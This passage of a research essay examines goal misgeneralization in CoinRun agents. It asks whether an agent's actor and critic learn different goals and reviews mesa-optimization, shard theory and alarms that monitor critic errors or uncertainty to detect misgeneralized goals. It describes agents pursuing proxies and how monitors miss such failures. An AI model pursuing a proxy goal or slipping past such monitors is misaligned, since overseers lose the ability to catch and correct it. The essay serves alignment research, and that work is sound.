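Moon and colleagues compared their critic's predictions with the true values at the start of training levels. The critic predicted too little reward early in training, but its predictions later approached the true values. Langosco and colleagues did not report this comparison for levels where the coin had been moved.

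Moon and colleagues also measured whether an update that improves the critic's prediction for one state improves its predictions for others. In agents trained with phasic policy gradient, this happened less as the number of training levels rose, which suggests that the critic was memorizing states. Its errors in a test level may therefore come from unfamiliar scenery. As a control, the experimenter should first measure the errors in new levels with the coin in its usual place, and attribute only the additional error to moving the coin.

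### Controls

All six experiments need reference agents whose goals are already known. An agent that trained with coins in random places should have a robust actor and a robust critic. If an agent trained with invisible coins, neither its actor nor its critic can have learned to track the sight of a coin. An experiment that gives the same result for both agents cannot show whether a third agent's actor or critic is robust.

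Langosco and colleagues used a simpler baseline for the actor, which was how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see. Even agents that had never trained with moved coins missed the coin less often than they would have at this baseline rate. The coin may therefore have had a small effect on the actor, which an experimenter would overlook by recording only whether an agent "pursues" or "ignores" coins.

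Experiments also need to control for capability failure, which can look like a new goal if the experimenter records only missed rewards. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent, controlled by a decision tree, that trained on a grid with the goal always in the top right corner and lava always in the same place. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. This is weak evidence that the agent was competently pursuing anything, though the case study presents it as goal misgeneralization. Scoring the agent on the suspected proxy as well, as the minimax-regret study did, helps to separate capability failure from goal misgeneralization. A critic needs a similar check, because its values in an unfamiliar level may not rise towards anything.

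The experimenter should also test the actor and critic both in a shared network and in separate networks. If they disagree only when their networks are separate, they probably learned different features. If they also disagree in a shared network, they may be using the same features differently.

Each condition also needs several trained agents, and training them in CoinRun takes a lot of compute. Training ten agents for each of the five groups in the varied-level experiment would take about 1,500 hours on one graphics processor.

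### Inferring a reward and training on it

Competence is hard to measure without first assuming a goal. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) treated capability and alignment with the intended goal as separate dimensions of robustness, but acknowledged that neither had an obvious measure.

A commenter, William_S, suggested a way to measure capability. Researchers would infer a reward function from the agent's behaviour outside training, train a new agent on that reward until it did as well as the original, and count the training steps. More steps would mean that the original agent was more capable. If an agent got stuck against a wall, the inferred reward might be just for staying there, and a new agent would learn to do that almost immediately. An agent that crossed a whole level and ran past the coin would be much harder to match.

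The same procedure could compare an actor with its critic. The experimenter would infer one reward from the actor's behaviour and another from the lookahead policy's, then train a new agent on each reward. If one new agent goes right and the other goes to the coin in levels not used to infer the rewards, the actor and critic probably learned different goals.

However, the number of steps depends on more than competence. Potential-based shaping can make a task much quicker to learn, so two rewards that explain the original agent equally well may give very different counts. The measurement is also circular, because inferring a reward requires assuming how competently the agent plans, which is what the count is meant to measure.

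### Environments that could host the experiments

Some recent test suites already contain much of what these experiments need. The minimax-regret study includes a maze in which cheese and a dish share a square in training but are apart in the test. If that square were also always in the same corner during training, the test could separate the goal, the cheese, from two proxies, the dish and the corner. In another maze, the study scored policies on 122 positions of the cheese, keeping the walls and starting square the same. Evaluating the critic with the mouse on every free square in each version would take only about 15,000 evaluations. The study's software also calculates the best possible return in each maze, so an experimenter could check the critic's values against correct ones.

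The 2026 study of sequential training tested 298 agents in 276 environments, one for each pair of 24 objects. Its agents trained for 3 million steps per stage, compared with 200 million in CoinRun. For agents trained without distracting objects, giving each object a single score correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often for 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. An experimenter could therefore rank all 24 objects by the actor's preferences and compare that ranking with the critic's.

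The critic's values should also be easier to read in these mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step, and the discount factor is 0.95. When the goal is five steps away, the correct value is about 0.25 higher after a step towards it than after a step away, on a scale from −2 to 1. The equivalent difference in CoinRun is 0.02 on a scale of 10. But the actor and critic are single layers on top of the same features, and the researchers trained each sequence only once, so the varied-level experiment would need new agents.

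*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a gridworld with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passes a useless key. The study found that such objects systematically influenced the agent. Equally good routes can reveal a preference too weak to make an agent give up reward, and the three-branch experiment could use them too. The study tests only behaviour. To include a critic, researchers would need a model trained with PPO and the value function trained alongside it.

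The quickest way to start may be with the agents that Garcin and colleagues trained and released, which include both shared and separate networks for the Procgen games. In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, so an experimenter could move it and use these agents for every test that needs no further training.

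## What a disagreement reveals about learned objectives

An experimenter who finds that an agent's actor heads one way while its critic's values rise in another direction might conclude that the agent has two goals. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion:

1. The actor and the critic trained on the same reward.
2. Both did well in training. The actor collected the reward and the critic predicted it.
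3. In an unfamiliar situation, the actor takes the agent to one place and the critic's values rise towards another.
4. The same reward therefore led to two different results, so something besides the reward helped to determine what each part learned.

### Testing the steps

The actor and the critic share a reward but not a training signal, since PPO trains the actor on advantages and the critic on returns. This difference may explain why they disagree, which supports the conclusion that something besides the reward shaped what they learned. The argument is weaker for a language-model critic that is given a worked solution, because a disagreement may then come from the extra input.

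The training levels matter as much as the reward, because no ordinary CoinRun level separated the coin from the end wall. Langosco and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that many patterns explain the training data equally well. They argue that goal misgeneralization is then unavoidable unless the learner's inductive biases, its tendencies to prefer some patterns, happen to match what the designers want.

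*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of agents that learn to predict whether code is correct and behave differently only on adversarial code. Under the paper's definition, a learned goal substantially diverges from the intended one if, in some new environment, every policy that is optimal for the learned goal performs very badly on the intended one. If the intended goal is to reach the coin, a learned goal of heading right meets this definition in a level where the coin lies off the route, but not in one where the agent cannot avoid touching it.

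An actor that runs past the coin is enough to show that the reward did not determine its goal. If the critic disagrees with the actor, the training levels did not determine the proxy either, because levels that taught every learner to "go right" should have taught the critic the same goal. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases, though a single pair could also differ by chance.

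A critic's performance in training is also easy to overestimate, as it was for the language-model critics that could barely tell a good next step from a bad one. Such a critic's ranking of unfamiliar states may be mostly noise.

### A bad forecast or a different goal?

A sceptic can accept all four steps and still deny that the critic has a goal. On this view, the CoinRun agent's only goal was to move right, and its critic was an unreliable forecast of reward. The critic predicted reward at the wall, but the agent received none there.

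This objection does not change the conclusion about the reward, because a forecast that is consistently wrong in one direction also depends on something the reward did not determine. But it does refute the claim that two goals were competing for control of the agent, since a frozen actor chooses every action.

However, the same objection applies to the actor, which could also have no goal, only a habit of pressing "right". The best evidence against this is that the actor clears pits and dodges enemies in levels it has never seen. A critic can't show such competence until an experimenter lets it choose the moves through the lookahead policy. If that policy steered the agent around obstacles to the wall, the word "goal" would suit the critic about as well as the actor. If the agent wandered or got stuck, "bad forecast" would be a better description.

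### Why agreement shows so little

If a competent policy and a competent value function disagree, either at least one of them has the wrong goal or the value function's estimates do not measure a goal at all. The disagreement does not show which one to trust, and in CoinRun neither had kept the intended goal.

A policy and its value function can agree when the agent succeeds, but also when they share a mistake. For example, KataGo's policy and value heads both treated a ring of stones as safe when it was bound to be captured. Further training can also remove a disagreement without improving the policy, as when a robust critic's predictions shrink to zero.

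An invented example shows how much depends on the ways the parts can fail. Suppose that, before any test, the actor and the critic each have a 20 per cent chance of being robust:

| How the parts learn | Chance that the actor is robust if they agree | Chance that the actor is robust if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with one possible proxy | 6% | 50% |
| Independently, with ten equally likely proxies | 38% | 18% |
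| From shared features that give both the same goal | 20% | They never disagree |

With only one possible proxy, the policy and value function both learn it 64 per cent of the time and are both robust only 4 per cent of the time, so agreement is evidence that they have learned the proxy. With ten proxies, two faulty parts rarely learn the same one, so agreement becomes evidence that both are robust. If shared features give both parts the same goal, agreement is certain and provides no evidence either way.

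Real agents are unlikely to learn each of ten possible proxies equally often. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. The actor and the critic train on the same screens, so each is likely to learn one of the same few proxies.

Agreement is especially weak evidence in a shared network, where the policy and value function depend on the same features. A disagreement there is more surprising, but it may depend on how the designers balanced the two training objectives. According to a 2026 text also called *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the features may serve one part poorly if the other part's objective dominates. An experimenter could retrain the agent with a different balance to see whether the disagreement persists.

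### A single internal objective

People who refer to "the agent's goal" assume that the agent has exactly one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a kind of agent for which this could be true. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

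Training is an optimizer because it searches for network parameters that earn reward. It might produce a network that also runs a search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. The mesa-objective is the objective used in that inner search. It can differ from the behavioural objective, which is the one an observer would infer from the agent's actions. Even an object that runs no search, such as a bottle cap, has a behavioural objective, though only the trivial one of behaving as it does.

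In their example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red and earns a reward for reaching a door. In a new maze where the doors are blue and other objects are red, it might head for the doors, which would make it robustly aligned. If it headed for the red objects instead, it would be pseudo-aligned, because its objective matched the reward only in training.

An agent whose actor and critic disagree may still have a single internal objective. The actor might run a search that doesn't use the critic's output, in which case the actor would have an objective and the critic would only supply a forecast. Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a mesa-optimizer is a network running a search, not a smaller agent hidden inside the network, so a separate critic output is not evidence of a second agent.

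The case would be different if the value function did its own planning. Hubinger and colleagues cite TreeQN, an agent that searches a tree of possible futures when calculating its action values. If an actor and a critic both learned to plan in this way, they could have different mesa-objectives, and consistent disagreement between them would be some evidence that their mesa-objectives differed.

The CoinRun experiments do not settle whether trained agents have internal objectives. An agent can move right without search, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many trained networks will have no mesa-objective. They assume that an agent that searches will have a coherent objective, but acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

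### Many context-dependent drives

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues instead that reward makes agents trained with methods such as PPO more likely to take certain actions in certain situations, but that the trained agents do not necessarily seek reward. For example, an agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin may learn to grab rubbish whenever it appears near the centre of its view.

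Turner's argument also uses a red object. If the goal is the only red thing in training, selecting agents for reward selects them equally for reaching red things. Training therefore gives no special advantage to agents that care about reward itself. Shard theory, a related proposal, describes an agent's values as a collection of drives that past reward strengthened and that particular contexts activate.

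A disagreement between the actor and the critic is unsurprising on this account, because they learned by different rules. The same wall might make the actor more likely to keep running and make the critic predict that a reward will come soon. Neither response has to be the agent's real goal. An experimenter would learn more by finding out which situations trigger each response.

Some readers objected that the argument requires a proxy that matches the reward almost perfectly, because if the two differed even slightly, training could favour agents that attended to the reward. The reply was that training can also favour a policy for other reasons, such as simplicity, and that an agent may never explore the situations where the proxy and the reward differ. CoinRun fits the account well because the coin was always at the wall in its ordinary levels. But it cannot test whether an agent cares about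 reward itself, because touching the coin and receiving the reward always happen together.

In Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests, the keys an agent has collected appear as icons in a corner of the screen. They observed that the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these icons instead of opening the remaining chests. This mistake looks like a context-dependent drive, in which the sight of a key may have triggered the agent to approach it. But an agent whose only objective was to collect keys would do the same if it could not tell an icon from a real key.

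*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* provides more systematic evidence from maze agents. Each agent's network had 4.8 million parameters, but a model with only ten variables per agent, as many as there were colours and shapes, predicted the agents' choices well. It predicted them better than a version based only on the last stage of training. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour. When the goals in both stages shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the new feature beside it gained less than it would have on its own.

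This looks like a set of drives attached to separate features, but a single objective can produce the same choices if the drives add up. Suppose an agent values crosses at 2 and redness at 1. A red cross then scores 3 and a black cross 2, and the agent chooses the red cross with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or about 0.73, under the study's formula. An agent with the single objective "2 for a cross plus 1 for red" would make the same choices. To support the many-drives account, an experimenter would have to find that preferences between the same two objects change with their surroundings. The study tested only behaviour, so it does not show whether the critics valued the same features.

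What "goal" refers to also depends on whether the agent is still learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while people also learn from the results as they act. Only the actor's target matters for a frozen agent's behaviour, but if the agent keeps learning, its measure of success matters too because it will change what the agent pursues later.

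### The critic as an alarm

A program that treated disagreement as a sign of failure and stopped the agent would not have worked well in CoinRun. The critic's value did not depend on the coin, so the program would not have stopped the agent when the actor ran past it. With the permeable wall, the value fell only after the agent had gone through.

The program could instead monitor the critic's prediction error, which is the same calculation as the one-step advantage. Suppose a critic ignores the coin and predicts a reward of 10 at the wall, with a discount factor of 0.999. If the program knows the true reward, the errors are:

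| Event | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| The agent runs past the coin | About 0 |
| The agent hits the coin by accident, 100 steps before the wall | About +0.95 |
| The agent stands against a solid wall | −0.01 per step |
| The agent passes through a permeable wall and the value falls from 10 to 6 | About −4 |

The alarm would miss the agent's mistake of getting stuck against the wall, but could go off when the agent succeeds by accident. While the agent is stuck, the critic keeps predicting that the reward is one step away, so the error is only −0.01, and random variation of 0.1 in the critic's values would hide it. The permeable wall produces a clear signal, but ordinary levels do not have permeable walls.

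A robust critic would do better, though slowly. Each step away from the coin would give an error of about −0.02, so the errors would total about −1 after 50 steps. The program would have to add up errors over many steps instead of reacting to each one.

The formula used to calculate the temporal difference error can matter too. Researchers have used two formulas interchangeably. One compares successive predictions, and the other compares a prediction with a target calculated from the reward and the next prediction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) reports that the two can give increasingly different numbers as networks become more nonlinear. An alarm threshold chosen for one may therefore not suit the other.

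An alarm also needs a critic that detects the change. Designers could train such a critic on levels with moved coins, but they could use the same levels to train the actor. The alarm would be most useful for changes that nobody anticipated, but there is no general reason to trust the critic more than the actor on those changes. The alarm can still work if the critic is sometimes wrong, as long as the critic and the actor make different mistakes.

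### Tests of other warning signals

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a critic's values can be used to detect goal misgeneralization. The closest experiment is a 2024 study by Trinh and colleagues, who let CoinRun agents ask for help. The helper, another agent trained on levels with moved coins, supplied the next action. The team tested five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 levels, all based on the actor's probabilities. With one measure, the agent asked for help whenever its most likely action had a low probability.

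The agent asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random times improved performance more than asking based on any of the five uncertainty measures, so the benefit of asking doesn't show that the measures detected the misplaced coin. The team also tried a program that detects unusual observations, and its best version did only about as well as asking at random.

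Trinh and colleagues trained two alarms on the test levels themselves to find out whether a better alarm was possible. One received the raw image and triggered a request for help 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received the agent's internal features and went off 6.1 per cent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 per cent when it was absent. It tended to go off near ledges, where the coin often lay. The agent's features apparently lacked information in the image that a good alarm needs.

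*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking the expert at random was again surprisingly effective. For alarms trained on the test conditions, including the raw observation as an input helped in 15 of the 19 environments. The methods could use observations, internal features and action probabilities, but not the critic's values. The CoinRun test also changed the difficulty of the levels rather than the position of the coin, so it mainly tested capability.

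*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) reports that alarms based on value uncertainty can account for randomness in the environment but cannot identify perturbations as out of distribution. The paper's own detector learns to reconstruct transitions between states and flags large reconstruction errors. It sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees a chosen detection rate, and it improved detection by up to 17 per cent over earlier methods. But an agent may still pursue the right goal in an unfamiliar situation, so a new background could trigger the alarm even while the agent heads for the coin.

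*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a check that is closer to a critic. The agents plan by proposing target states, and a learned estimator evaluates each target, partly on whether the agent can reach it, and can reject bad ones. Estimating reachability would help with impossible targets, but it would not by itself reject the end wall in CoinRun, which is easy to reach.

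*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tries to prevent the problem during training instead. Regret is the gap between a policy's return in a level and the best possible return there, and the method tries to minimize the largest regret across levels. The paper proves that, in its setting, policies that come close to this minimum do not misgeneralize. In the experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly generated levels, but they did not always find such policies. Unlike a comparison between the actor and its own critic, regret measures the agent against an external standard, the best return available under the true reward, so it can expose a proxy that the actor and critic share.
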